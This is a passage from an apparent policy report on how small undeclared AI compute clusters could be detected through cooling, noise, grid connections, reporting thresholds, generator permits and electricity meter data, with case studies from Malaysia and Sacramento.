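| 16 H100s | 6 tons | 1.4 m³/s | 2,500 sq ft | 900 sq ft |
| 100 H100s | 36 tons | 8.8 m³/s | 15,600 sq ft | 5,400 sq ft |
| 256 H100s | 93 tons | 23 m³/s | 40,000 sq ft | 13,900 sq ft |
| 600 H100s | 218 tons | 53 m³/s | 94,000 sq ft | 33,000 sq ft |

About 4.2 million of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have 10,000 square feet or less, so adding enough cooling for a hundred H100s to a randomly chosen building would usually push its cooling capacity per square foot past the office range. This makes capacity per floor area a better test than equipment type, though it has two weaknesses.

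Many ordinary buildings also have dense cooling. People give off heat and need fresh air, so crowded rooms need far more cooling for their size than offices do. Telker's figures are 132 square feet per ton for restaurants and 115 for places of worship. The survey has 286,000 food-service buildings and 439,000 places of worship, together 12 percent of the stock. An observer who knows what a building is for can rule these out, but that requires information beyond the equipment.

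Measurement error also makes a cluster's cooling hard to detect. A person standing a metre or two away can read a cooling unit's capacity on its nameplate, but an analyst looking from the air has to infer it from the unit's size and number of fans. Epoch AI does this for large data centers and notes that, based on manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the estimate, although the errors it has seen in practice are smaller. Adding the cluster to an average office building multiplies the cooling by 1.8, an increase that an error of a factor of two would hide. Builders also install spare units, which raise the apparent capacity even though there is no additional heat to remove.

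### Cooling on a winter night

A cluster needs cooling even on a January night, when an empty office needs heat. At Telker's winter design temperature of 0 °F (−18 °C), the average office building needs about 100 kW of heating, while the 100-chip cluster at full load has to remove 127.5 kW of heat.

To use this difference, an observer has to establish that outdoor equipment is cooling the building rather than heating it. Packaged units heat 2.2 million buildings, many of them with a furnace, so a rooftop unit that runs its blower all night may be supplying heat. Heat pumps, which heat 673,000 buildings by running the refrigerant cycle in reverse, are even more confusing because those that draw on outside air also run their outdoor fans in cold weather. The air they blow out is colder than their surroundings, whereas a condenser's is warmer, so a thermometer in the airstream would distinguish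 the two immediately. A thermal camera might do so from farther away.

A building can still need cooling when its compressors are silent. In cold weather, many systems switch to an economizer, which cools with outside air, directly or through a water loop, with the compressors off. The survey found economizers in 747,000 buildings. Fans still have to move the heat out, but they may be inside the building or running slowly.

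Many ordinary buildings also need cooling in winter. About 706,000 have walk-in refrigerators or freezers, 1.24 million have a server closet, 116,000 have a data center and 69,000 have large cold-storage areas. A restaurant's walk-in refrigerator sheds far less heat than a hundred H100s, so an observer who could measure how much heat a building sheds, as well as when, would rule out most of these. If only the data centers and large cold stores remained, with no overlap between them, they would make up 3.1 percent of commercial buildings. In a region with a million commercial buildings and twenty clusters, that would leave about 31,000 candidates, or more than 1,500 for each cluster. Some of these would be too small to be mistaken for a cluster, but supermarkets with long rows of refrigerated cases would add other candidates.

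### Noise and vibration

Fans and compressors make a steady sound and shake the ground slightly. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss measuring this sound and vibration, along with the computers' electromagnetic emissions, as geophysical methods. They conclude that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so these methods can help confirm a suspicion but are not suitable for searching a region. They give no distances.

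A rough calculation supports this for sound. Noise from a small source in the open falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the cluster's outdoor units together produce 60 decibels at 10 metres, which is plausible for equipment of this size but not measured, the sound would fall to 40 decibels at 100 metres, about the background level of a quiet neighbourhood at night. A 600-chip site with six times as many identical units would be about 8 decibels louder, and its sound would fall to 40 decibels at 245 metres. Walls, wind and traffic could shorten these distances considerably, and a microphone tuned to a fan's pitch could extend them.

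A microphone with a range of 100 metres covers about 0.03 square kilometres, so a city of 100 square kilometres would need more than 3,000 of them. They would also pick up supermarket condensers and hospital chillers. A fan of a given model sounds the same whether it removes heat from accelerators or freezers, and both kinds of cooling typically hum steadily through the night. The sound of a cluster's cooling might rise and fall with its computing jobs instead of the weather, but to distinguish it this way, an observer would need to record for days beside a building already under suspicion.

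Vibration probably has a shorter range in most places, because soil absorbs it and traffic and other machinery produce vibration too. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it most useful for underground sites, where a seismic sensor on the surface can detect machinery hidden from cameras. The sensor would still have to be close by, and a pump or ventilation fan in an ordinary basement would produce much the same signal.

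## Grid connections, permits and reporting rules by size

An observer can search paperwork remotely, without being close enough to a building to hear its fans. A building needs a grid connection, a backup generator often needs an air-pollution permit, and some countries require data centers above a certain size to report their energy use. An observer can learn a good deal about sites of several megawatts from these records. However, a cluster of a hundred H100s may appear in none of them, because 166 kW is an ordinary commercial load and is below the main reporting thresholds.

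### From the street to the main switch

The grid carries power over long distances at high voltage, often above 100,000 volts, because this reduces the current and so the energy lost as heat in the wires. A substation lowers the voltage to between about 4,000 and 35,000 volts, and lines called feeders carry the power through the streets. Near the customer, a distribution transformer (a drum on a pole or a metal box on the ground) lowers the voltage again to the service voltage. Larger commercial buildings usually receive three-phase power, which uses three alternating currents a third of a cycle apart, at 208 or 480 volts in the United States and 400 volts in Europe.

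The current a building needs follows from a standard formula:

power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The power factor accounts for current that flows back and forth without delivering energy, and 0.95 is a reasonable value for servers and their cooling. With that value, the 100-chip cluster needs 210 amps at 480 volts. American wiring rules generally require 25 percent extra capacity for loads that run three hours or more, so an electrician would plan for 263 amps and probably install a 400-amp service. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger site. Transformer sizes are in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which are kilowatts divided by the power factor.

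| Facility power | Current at 480 V | With 25% added | Next common service size | Next standard transformer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 25 A | 32 A | 100 A | 30 kVA |
| 166 kW | 210 A | 263 A | 400 A | 225 kVA |
| 1 MW | 1,266 A | 1,583 A | 1,600 A | 1,500 kVA |

A modern American house often has a 200-amp connection at 240 volts, or 48 kVA, which could supply the 20 kW site. The 400-amp service for a hundred H100s is common in small commercial buildings. A one-megawatt site needs the kind of supply that a large office or small factory has, still at 480 volts and from a single transformer.

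A data center that draws tens of megawatts would take power at transmission voltage and have its own substation, a fenced yard of large transformers and switches. At 480 volts, a 50 MW site would need about 63,000 amps, far more than ordinary building wiring can carry. At 138,000 volts it needs only 220 amps, about the same current as the 100-chip cluster needs at 480 volts.

### What a connection request leaves on file

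In much of Europe, a business agrees with its network operator on a maximum power, called its contracted capacity. American utilities more often size their equipment to the customer's estimate of its demand. Either way, a new connection starts with an application, which typically gives the address, voltage, main switch size and expected load. Many forms also ask for separate load figures for lighting, air conditioning, motors and other equipment. An inspector with access to the file might therefore notice a request for 130 kW of computer equipment at a small office.

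The utility's engineers then check whether the nearest transformer and the feeder behind it can carry the extra load. A 12,470-volt feeder carrying 400 amps can deliver about 8.6 megavolt-amperes. The 100-chip cluster would take 2 percent of that, and a 1 MW site 12 percent. In most places the smaller request would need at most a new transformer and some cable. The larger one is more likely to prompt a study of the feeder, and could require reinforcement if the feeder were already nearly full. The size at which a study becomes necessary varies with the spare capacity at that location and the utility's own rules.

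For very large sites, the utility has to model the wider network and may have to build new lines. The German internet-industry association eco says a connection commitment in Germany can take up to seven years. Rules for rationing grid capacity also tend to start above the size of a small cluster. In November 2024, Germany's network regulator proposed a method for allocating connection capacity that covered only grid levels above low voltage, according to the data-center association GDA (2026). A load of 166 kW can often connect at low voltage, where that method would not apply.

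Outsiders mostly cannot see connection files. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, notes in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that planned power plants appear in queues that anyone can download, but data centers do not. Koopmanschap and Barten list utility cooperation as a requirement for monitoring power consumption, and searching connection requests would require it too. An inspector working under a treaty might get that cooperation, but a foreign government working alone probably would not.

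### Capacity a building already has

A new or enlarged connection leaves a request on file, but using existing capacity may leave none. Suppose a workshop that drew 500 kW during the day closes, and its building is then used to house a hundred H100s. The existing supply is three times as large as the cluster needs. The utility's file would contain the workshop's original application, perhaps decades old, and a change of account name.

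The same can happen without a change of occupant. If a business has a 500 kVA transformer and a peak demand of 300 kVA, it can add another 175 kVA within the transformer's rating. Many utilities require customers to give notice before adding a large load, so some of these additions leave a record. The installation may also need a local electrical permit, but the permit usually describes circuits and panels and doesn't have to mention the machines they supply. In a building with one meter and many tenants, the landlord is the utility's customer, and a tenant may arrange for new equipment with the landlord alone.

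Even a complete list of new connections includes only customers who asked for capacity. An inspector would have to add every building with enough spare capacity, which utilities rarely publish for individual buildings. The list would be much longer at 166 kW than at 1 MW, since few small buildings have a spare megawatt. Separate meter readings taken after connection could show that a building's electricity use had risen from a low level.

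### Laws that require a report

Several governments have or are considering rules that would create an official record of data centers above a certain size. The European laws are mainly about energy efficiency, the British bill is about cyber security, and the American rules are meant to keep the grid stable and decide who pays for it. None was written to find undeclared AI clusters. The table converts each threshold to a number of H100s running at full rated power, assuming a PUE of 1.3 where the law counts the whole site.

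| Rule | Threshold | In H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Energy Efficiency Act | 300 kW of connected load | about 180 | Law since 2023, with a bill to raise the threshold |
| EU, Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of IT power | about 390 | In force since October 2023 |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 MW of IT power (10 MW for a company's own data center) | about 780 (7,800) | Bill of November 2025 |
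| US, federal rules for large loads | more than 20 MW | about 12,000 | Proposal of October 2025 |
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | about 45,000 | Law since June 2025 |

A hundred H100s in a building of their own would fall below all five thresholds. The German threshold is the closest, at about 11 times the power of a 16-chip cluster, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The Texas threshold is about 450 times the power of the 100-chip cluster.

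Germany's 300 kW threshold refers to the rated power of the connection without redundancy, according to a guide to the Act by Bitkom (2024), a German technology association. It therefore includes cooling but not spare equipment. The EU threshold counts only the installed computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.3, 500 kW of IT power is 650 kW at the meter, so the gap between the two thresholds is larger than the nominal 200 kW.

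Germany may soon raise the size at which a data center has to report, from about 180 H100s to about 390. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), a bill sent to the upper house in June, defines a data center as one with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. GDA welcomed the same change in an April draft because it brings Germany back to the European level. Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, expected parliament to pass the weakened law in November.

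Thresholds in kilowatts also cover a smaller share of small-scale computing as chips improve. One Vera Rubin rack, equal to about 291 H100s at 16-bit precision, would draw 295 kW at the meter, just under Germany's current limit. Two racks, with 454 kW of IT power, would be below the EU threshold but have more than 36 times the computing capacity that the MIRI draft would allow without registration. A rule meant to track AI would have to count chips or operations, as the draft treaties do.

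Reporting thresholds apply to a whole data center, so a cluster of a hundred H100s in a 2 MW colocation building is part of a site that has to report. Germany's 2023 Act also defines a separate class for operators who run their own equipment in someone else's data center. This class starts at 50 kW, or about 39 H100s, so a tenant with a hundred would qualify. The proposed bill keeps the class and drops the 50 kW threshold, but it would cover tenants only in buildings that reach 500 kW.

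A report on the building would still contain little information about the cluster. Under the EU's reporting rules, operators give the names and contact details of the owner and operator, the municipality, and the type of data center, such as enterprise or colocation. The types describe who uses the building, and an AI cluster could fit any of them.

Compliance is also a problem, though its size is hard to establish. Germany published its first data-center register in August 2026. Burtscher counts 319 data centers listed by name and 166 that reported anonymously, together 24 percent of the estimated 2,000 that were obliged to report. The true rate must be higher, because the 2,000 include all sites with a connection above 100 kW, while the legal threshold is 300 kW, so an unknown number owed no report. The estimate also comes from voluntary industry surveys. Operators may also publish their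 figures on their own websites or on a notice outside the building. Spot checks of the websites of operators missing from the register found little, and nobody checked for notices outside the buildings.

The register does help with the earlier problem of guessing a site's PUE. About a third of the individually reported data centers have a PUE above 1.5. At 1.5, Germany's 300 kW threshold corresponds to about 157 H100s instead of 181. But these sites are all large enough to report, and smaller server rooms may be less efficient.

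### Permits for backup generators

Diesel generators keep a data center running when the grid fails. They emit soot and nitrogen oxides, so American states regulate them through air permits, which are usually public records. These permits are one of the few ways to list data centers without help from the owners or utilities. Epoch AI, for example, combines permits with satellite imagery to estimate the power of the largest AI sites.

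The news organisation Business Insider made the broadest attempt. Its reporters asked every state and Washington, DC, for data-center generator permits, traced the applicants to their parent companies and published a map in 2025. *American Data Centers* (2025), a programmer's analysis of the data behind the map, counted 1,240 entries. Of these, 156 are marked as possible hyperscale sites, the very large kind that cloud companies run, and 880 as not hyperscale. The rest are sites with several permits, redacted entries and entries where this field is blank. Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) added permits issued through December 2025, which raised the total to 1,416, including some data centers that have not been built yet.

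A typical permit gives the address, the applicant, and the number and size of the generators. The applicant's name may not reveal whose data center it is. For example, the entry for an Apple data center in Arizona is in the name of Platypus Development LLC. The permit also doesn't include the site's electricity use, so Business Insider estimates it from the generators' total capacity. The estimate is 25 percent of capacity if the site has a complete duplicate set of generators, and 40 percent if it has only some spare units. The Apple site's generators can supply 186 MW, so its estimated use is 47 MW in the first case and 74 MW in the second.

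The method is very sensitive to spare equipment when a site has only one or two generators. If the 100-chip cluster had a single 250 kW generator, the same percentages would give 63 to 100 kW, or 38 to 60 H100s at full rating. With a second generator as a spare, the range would be 125 to 200 kW, which includes the true figure of 166 kW. An analyst with only the permit would not know which case applied.

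Permit searches find some small sites. At least one entry in the 2025 data lists only 100 kW of generators. Business Insider also counted 38 data centers for Meta, which says it has 28 and that some of the others are offices. Those buildings had permits with industry codes for data centers, perhaps because the generators support small server rooms. They account for about 0.2 percent of Meta's estimated data-center electricity use. A permit search could find a cluster in an office the same way, but it would also find ordinary office servers with the same code.

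Most permitted generators are far larger than a small cluster needs. Breathe Project, an American clean-air group, reports that Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 data-center generators by the end of 2025, totaling 27 GW. That averages about 2.6 MW each, or 15 times the full load of a hundred H100s. States set their own rules on which engines need a permit, and many exempt small emergency units. Some small clusters may have no generator. A training job can resume from its last checkpoint after a power cut, so a battery that lasts long enough for an orderly shutdown may be enough.

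Even some large operators' sites are missing from the permit data. Equinix says it had 79 American data centers in operation or under construction at the end of 2025, but Business Insider found permits for only 56. Its article *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) also reports that states partly or fully redacted the permits for 17 of Google's 53 data centers and four of Meta's 38, under trade secret exemptions. Some of the newest sites have their own power plants and no backup generators, so they are either missing from the data or look much smaller than they are.

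Other counts suggest that many more small data centers are missing from the permit survey. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) uses data on about 2,800 operational data centers, roughly twice the number in the permit survey, although the two lists may define a data center differently. The 1,416 permitted sites would be only about 1 percent of the 116,000 commercial buildings with data centers in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's 2018 survey. Most of those data centers are probably single rooms that draw much less than 166 kW, but a cluster of a hundred H100s would look more like one of them than like the sites on Business Insider's map.

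## What electricity meters show beside offices, crypto mines and small data centers

A cluster too small for any register or generator permit still has an electricity meter if it buys power from the grid. At full rating, a hundred H100s use about 121,000 kilowatt-hours a month, and the utility bills for all of it. The chance of identifying that customer from billing records depends mainly on how often the meter takes a reading and how many other customers have similar loads.

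### What a bill and a 15-minute reading contain

The simplest meter record is a monthly total of electricity use. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose estimating how much computation a site performed from its energy use, but they caution that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

A monthly electricity total can hide an AI run large enough to trigger monitoring under the MIRI draft. A hundred H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about 28 hours, using 4,700 kWh. In an office that normally uses 73,000 kWh a month, that would add 6 percent, as could a spell of hot weather. Reaching the prohibited level would take about 470,000 kWh over four months, which would be hard to miss on the same bills.

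Many business customers pay for their peak power as well as their energy, so their bills contain both figures. Dividing average power by peak power gives the load factor, which is 1 for a perfectly flat load:

load factor = energy used ÷ (peak power × hours in the period)

Load factor, the average power divided by the peak, distinguishes two customers whose monthly totals match. If a workshop and a cluster each use 120,000 kWh in a 730-hour month, the workshop has a load factor of 0.33 with a 500 kW peak, and the cluster has a load factor of 0.99 with a 166 kW peak.

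Interval data are meter readings taken every 15 to 60 minutes. They show when a building used its electricity, and a year of 15-minute readings contains 35,040 values, compared with 12 on monthly bills. At 15-minute intervals, the 28-hour training run would raise 112 consecutive readings. An analyst can also calculate a day-night ratio by dividing a building's average power in its busy hours by its average power in its quiet hours.

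### Load curves of AI clusters and ordinary buildings

Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night. Koopmanschap and Barten list the exceptions: data centers, crypto mines, buildings with a lot of refrigeration, telecom exchanges and factories that run continuously. The table below gives calculated meter readings for several such sites. The power levels are illustrative and assume sites of roughly similar size; they were not measured at particular buildings.

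| Site | Day and night load | Peak | Annual use | Load factor | Day-night ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 218 and 50 kW | 300 kW | 0.88 GWh | 0.33 | 4.4 |
| Supermarket | 200 and 130 kW | 270 kW | 1.55 GWh | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Telecom exchange | 105 and 97 kW | 120 kW | 0.88 GWh | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| Small commercial data center | 150 and 135 kW | 165 kW | 1.25 GWh | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| Crypto mine, off 5% of the time | 166 kW when on | 166 kW | 1.38 GWh | 0.95 | 1.0 |
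| 100 H100s, training with a full queue | 149 kW | 166 kW | 1.31 GWh | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 100 H100s, serving office staff | 137 and 40 kW | 137 kW | 0.60 GWh | 0.50 | 3.4 |

"Day" means 50 working hours a week for the office and the cluster that serves its staff, 16 opening hours a day for the supermarket, and 12 hours a day for the exchange and the data center.

An office's electricity use falls after closing because most of its lights and ventilation turn off, while a supermarket's falls less because it has to keep food cold all night. Use is even steadier at a telecom exchange, the building where a phone company's lines meet its switching equipment, because that equipment, like most ordinary servers, draws almost as much power when lightly used as when busy.

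A search for load factors above 0.8 would find the training cluster and exclude the office and the supermarket, but it would also return the exchange, the data center and the mine. The differences among those four are too small to tell them apart, because real sites of each kind vary by more than that. For example, a half-empty data center that adds customers during the year would have a lower load factor than a full one.

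The same search would miss the cluster that serves office staff, because its load follows the working day. The 40 kW night load is a guess that adds fans, memory, network equipment and some cooling to the roughly 9 kW drawn by the idle accelerators and processors. A lower figure would make the curve look even more like an office's. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern to look for as high, continuous and flat, which fits a busy training cluster but not every use of the same hardware.

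### Telling an AI cluster from a crypto mine

A crypto mine runs machines that guess solutions to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays new coins for correct guesses. A common mining machine draws about 3.5 kW, so about 45 of them would match the 166 kW cluster. Each machine works without waiting for the others, and there is always another puzzle to solve, so the load stays almost perfectly flat until the owner switches it off.

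Owners shut down their mines when prices spike mostly to avoid expensive electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a mine of this size would spend about $140,000 a year on power, roughly what its machines cost at a few thousand dollars each. A hundred H100s would use a similar amount of power but cost about $3 million at mid-2025 prices, so leaving them idle for an afternoon would usually lose the owner more than it saved on electricity. A load that drops almost to zero whenever prices spike is therefore more likely to be a mine. This helps only where the customer pays hourly prices, because the owner of a small mine on a fixed tariff has no reason to shut it down.

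AI clusters also have interruptions. Suppose a cluster's draw falls from 166 to 40 kW for three minutes between jobs while the next one loads. If the gap lies within a single 15-minute interval, that reading falls by 25 kW, or 15 percent. An hourly reading would fall by only 6 kW. A 30-second pause to save a checkpoint would lower the 15-minute reading by 4 kW, a change that one cooling compressor could also cause by switching on or off. The faster swings of synchronized training average out within each interval and don't show in the readings.

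Readings taken every 15 minutes can show the irregular gaps of a computing queue, which would be evidence against mining. But those gaps would fit other computing that runs in batches, such as film rendering or weather modeling, as well as they fit AI. If an AI cluster always has another long job waiting, it may have few gaps, and its load curve can be nearly the same as a mine's for weeks.

A mine often cools its machines with only outside air and fans, so its power use barely changes with the temperature. A cluster cooled by compressors uses more power on hot afternoons. But the data center and the telecom exchange have compressors too, so this increase would help to rule out mines and little else.

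### A hundred chips in an office

Suppose the cluster is installed in the office in the table and adds a constant 166 kW. The office's peak rises from 300 to 466 kW and its average load from 100 to 266 kW. The load factor rises from 0.33 to 0.57, and annual use from 0.88 to 2.33 gigawatt-hours. The night load more than quadruples, from 50 to 216 kW, and the day-night ratio drops from 4.4 to 1.8.

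Anyone comparing the building's electricity use with its past use would see the difference on the first full monthly bill. Compared with other customers, however, the building now looks ordinary. Its load factor of 0.57 is close to the supermarket's. Its annual use is about what a 190,000-square-foot building would need at the US average of roughly 12.5 kWh per square foot, and 49,000 US commercial buildings are larger than 200,000 square feet.

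A utility that knew the building's use and size could make a better comparison. At the same average rate, the office would have about 70,000 square feet. Its night load would rise from 0.7 to 3.1 watts per square foot, which is high for an office after hours. But billing systems usually sort customers by tariff, and an office may share a tariff with shops, clinics and restaurants. The utility would have to match its accounts to property records, and the offices it picked out would still include every one with a large server room.

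A cluster that draws a constant 166 kW is the easiest to detect. If it ran at full power half the time and idled at 40 kW for the rest, it would add an average of 103 kW. The building's load factor would then be 0.44, which many offices reach without any accelerators. The building's annual use would still double, so a comparison with its past use is less sensitive to how busy the cluster is than load factor is.

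### Detecting a change

Change detection starts with a forecast of how much electricity the building would have used if nothing had changed. To make the forecast, an analyst fits a model to about a year of past readings, usually with outdoor temperature, the hour and the day of the week as inputs. The analyst then subtracts the forecast from each new reading and looks for a difference too large to be forecasting error.

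ASHRAE's Guideline 14, a standard for measuring energy savings in buildings, accepts a calibrated building model if that error is typically no more than 15 percent for monthly data or 30 percent for hourly data. If an analyst treats a difference of twice the monthly limit as significant, a cluster is noticeable only when it adds at least 30 percent to the building's average load. The table shows how large a building can be before a cluster's load is too small to notice.

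| Cluster | Added load | Added use per month | Noticeable if the building averaged less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 27 kW | 19,000 kWh | 90 kW |
| 100 H100s | 166 kW | 121,000 kWh | 550 kW |
| 256 H100s | 424 kW | 310,000 kWh | 1.4 MW |
| 600 H100s | 995 kW | 726,000 kWh | 3.3 MW |

By this measure, a 16-chip cluster is noticeable in a small office or shop, while a hundred chips could go unnoticed in a hospital. Many buildings are more predictable than the guideline requires, and the limits for those would be higher.

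Patience also improves the result. A method called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, adds up small differences that persist:

new sum = old sum + (reading − forecast) − allowance, or zero if that is negative

The allowance covers ordinary error, and an alarm sounds when the sum passes a set level. A 16-chip cluster in a building that averages 200 kW adds about 13 percent to the load, too little for the monthly test to detect. With an allowance of 5 percent, the sum grows by about 8 points a month and passes 30 in the fourth month. The drawback is that a gradual increase for any other reason builds up in the same way.

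An alarm means only that the building is using more electricity than it used to. New tenants, electric heating, a commercial kitchen or a row of car chargers could all trigger one. The method also needs records from before the cluster was installed. A cluster that opens a new account has no such records, and if a cluster was already running when the records began, the forecast includes its electricity use.

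### Separating one load from the rest

Load disaggregation uses the readings of a single meter to try to work out which equipment in a building is running. George Hart and colleagues developed the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. The building's total power is the sum of what its appliances draw, so when one switches on or off, the total rises or falls by that appliance's power. Software detects these changes, pairs each rise with a later fall of the same size, and compares the pairs with a library of known appliances.

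Identifying individual loads from a building's meter works best with readings every second or faster. In an office, dozens of devices may switch on and off within 15 minutes, and a meter that records at that interval captures only their average power. From 15-minute readings, an analyst can generally separate three broad kinds of load: those that vary with outdoor temperature, those that follow a schedule, and those that run continuously. A training cluster belongs mostly to the last kind, along with network equipment, some ventilation and much of the refrigeration.

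For the office, the analyst could estimate the constant load from the lowest overnight readings, 216 kW. If similar offices have a base load of about 50 kW, the extra load is about 166 kW, which in this case matches the actual figure. But if the normal base load could be anywhere from 30 to 90 kW, the estimate of the extra load would range from 126 to 186 kW. For a cluster of 16 chips, that uncertainty would be larger than the load itself.

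Published accuracy scores for disaggregation are a poor guide to how well the method would recognise a steady block of computing, because most of them concern household appliances, which switch on and off in recognisable ways. Even if disaggregation separated the cluster's load perfectly, it would show only the load's size and how it varies over time, and the load of a mine or a data center varies in the same way.

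### How many look-alikes there are

The usual count of small data centers comes from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated in 2023 that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. They also estimated that 335 to 1,325 were above 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten use both ranges. Pilz and Heim warned that their count of large sites was probably too low because it missed many companies' own data centers and many in China. Those gaps would affect the count of smaller sites at least as much, and the 2023 estimate predates most of the AI building boom.

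Koopmanschap and Barten cite the U.S. Energy Information Administration, which by 2024 had identified 137 American crypto mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of at least 75 MW, about 450 times the load of a hundred H100s. The list covers industrial mines, and a warehouse with 45 machines would be very unlikely to appear on it. The number of mines that resemble a small AI cluster is therefore unknown and could be far higher than 137.

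Ordinary commercial buildings are the largest group. The 5.92 million in the United States used about 1.2 trillion kWh in 2018, an average of 23 kW each. A building that averages 100 kW uses 876,000 kWh a year, so there could be at most 1.4 million such buildings, even if all the others used no electricity. For 166 kW, the limit is about 825,000. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore overstate the number when they write that a continuous load of 100 kW blends in with mid-size customers that have refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations, "of which the United States has millions."

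The true numbers must be well below these limits, since much of the electricity goes to very large buildings and to small ones. Even fewer buildings have a flat load. But the conclusion still holds. If only one in a hundred American commercial buildings had a steady load of this size, that would be 59,000 buildings, more than the highest estimate of small data centers worldwide.

### Malaysia's search for unpaid power

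Malaysia has probably conducted the largest search for hidden computing loads. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally to mine cryptocurrency between 2020 and August 2025. The ministry put the losses at about 4.6 billion ringgit, or $1.1 billion.

Many of these sites were probably similar in size to a small AI cluster. The average loss of about 333,000 ringgit per site would pay for 740,000 kWh at 0.45 ringgit per kWh, which is close to the country's recent average tariff. A hundred H100s use twice that much electricity in a year. The comparison is rough because some sites may have run for months and others for years. But a utility did find thousands of loads of tens to hundreds of kilowatts, many of them in ordinary shops and houses, which seems at first to contradict the idea that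 such loads are hard to find.

The utility had an advantage that would not carry over to a paying customer. It can install a meter at the transformer that supplies a street and compare that reading with its customers' bills:

missing energy = energy through the transformer − sum of customers' readings − expected losses in the wires

Comparing a transformer's output with its customers' metered use reveals unpaid electricity, whatever it powers, but would never flag a hundred H100s whose owner pays for the power. Suppose the customers' meters total 400 kW and the wires lose another 12 kW. If the transformer delivers 578 kW, 166 kW is unaccounted for, and inspectors know which street to visit. If the owner of the machines drawing that 166 kW paid for it, it would appear in the meter readings and nothing would be unaccounted for.

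Tenaga Nasional has also used drones with thermal cameras, hand-held instruments, and a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. These could in principle help find mines that pay for their power. However, the ministry's total of 13,827 covers only premises that took electricity illegally, so it doesn't show how many paying mines the same inspectors missed.

### Sacramento's search for cannabis farms

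A case in California is a closer parallel to looking for an AI cluster whose operator pays for its electricity. For about a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) helped police look for houses where people were illegally growing cannabis under electric lamps. Because the search used metered consumption, it could find customers who paid their bills. Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit over the practice, in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represented the plaintiffs. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) defends the practice.

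According to the city, a civilian police employee sent SMUD a batch of requests about every three months, each for one zip code. SMUD first listed every household that had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. The employee removed addresses outside the city and returned the list. SMUD then checked the remaining customers for loads that stayed high for 12 or 18 hours a day, because growers usually give young plants 18 hours of light and mature ones 12. Police received names, addresses and monthly totals, but not the detailed readings (hourly, according to EFF) that SMUD used for the check.

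In October 2023, the second step cut the list from 4,800 customers in the city to four. Three later rounds in 2024 ended with nine, six and nine customers. Customers who used less than 8,000 kWh generally received a warning letter with 30 days to correct any violation. Above that level, or where police had dealt with the address before, officers investigated further and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

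The city reports that 97 percent of 575 warrants that originated in SMUD's data between 2018 and 2023 led to the seizure of illegal crops. (Elsewhere, its brief gives nearly the same percentage as the share of cannabis investigations that began with SMUD's data.) The warrant figure is a high success rate for the whole process, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the meter test. A judge had approved each warrant based on other evidence, so the figure omits everyone who got a letter or a visit and had done nothing wrong.

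That group may have been large. According to EFF, SMUD gave police and other agencies more than 33,000 tips about high electricity use. SMUD's *2025 Overview* lists 682,221 customer contracts, or about 20 for every tip, though several tips could have concerned the same household. The tips and the warrants cover different agencies and years, so dividing one by the other would not give a proper error rate.

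EFF reports that SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could account for high electricity use, and that one analyst had personally used 3,500 kWh in a month. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, Nguyen, who had never grown cannabis, describes two visits from sheriff's deputies, one of whom called Nguyen a liar and threatened an arrest.

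Some of the errors came from people rather than the meter. EFF quotes an analyst who considered a home suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian," and says that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list before passing it on. More than 85 percent of the city's fines for home cannabis growing went to owners of Asian descent. When a test produces far more names than anyone can investigate, people have to choose whom to visit, and they may choose based on prejudice.

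The threshold also fell, from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to EFF. In October 2015, police asked for houses and warehouses using 5,000 or more, as recorded in EFF's *Stipulation re Voluminous Evidence* (2025). The city says police lowered the threshold because growers had adopted more efficient equipment. In average power, the threshold fell from 9.6 to 3.8 kW, or 60 percent in nine years. If the power needed for a given amount of computing keeps falling by a quarter each year, a threshold for AI clusters would have to fall by 60 percent in about three years, and each reduction would put more ordinary customers above it.

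Sacramento's method would have flagged a cluster in a house at the first step but dropped it at the second. Sixteen H100s at full rating use about 19,000 kWh a month, roughly seven times the 2,800 kWh threshold. But the second step looked for a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle, and a load that runs day and night has neither. An analyst looking for clusters would need to check for a flat load instead. That could work well in a neighbourhood of houses, since few homes draw 27 kW around the clock.

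A flat-load check would work much less well among businesses. The growers' lighting cycle cut Sacramento's list by a factor of 1,200 because hardly anything else in a home follows such a cycle. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings have a data center or a large cold store, so a flat-load check that removed every other building would shorten a list of businesses by a factor of only about 30. The growers were easier to identify because plants need darkness, while accelerators have no comparable need that would leave a distinctive pattern on the meter.

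### Who may search meter readings

The Sacramento program ended up in court because California law requires utilities to keep customers' electricity data confidential. Public utilities can disclose it under a court order, or to police for an "ongoing investigation." SMUD relied on the second exception, and its request form had that phrase preprinted.

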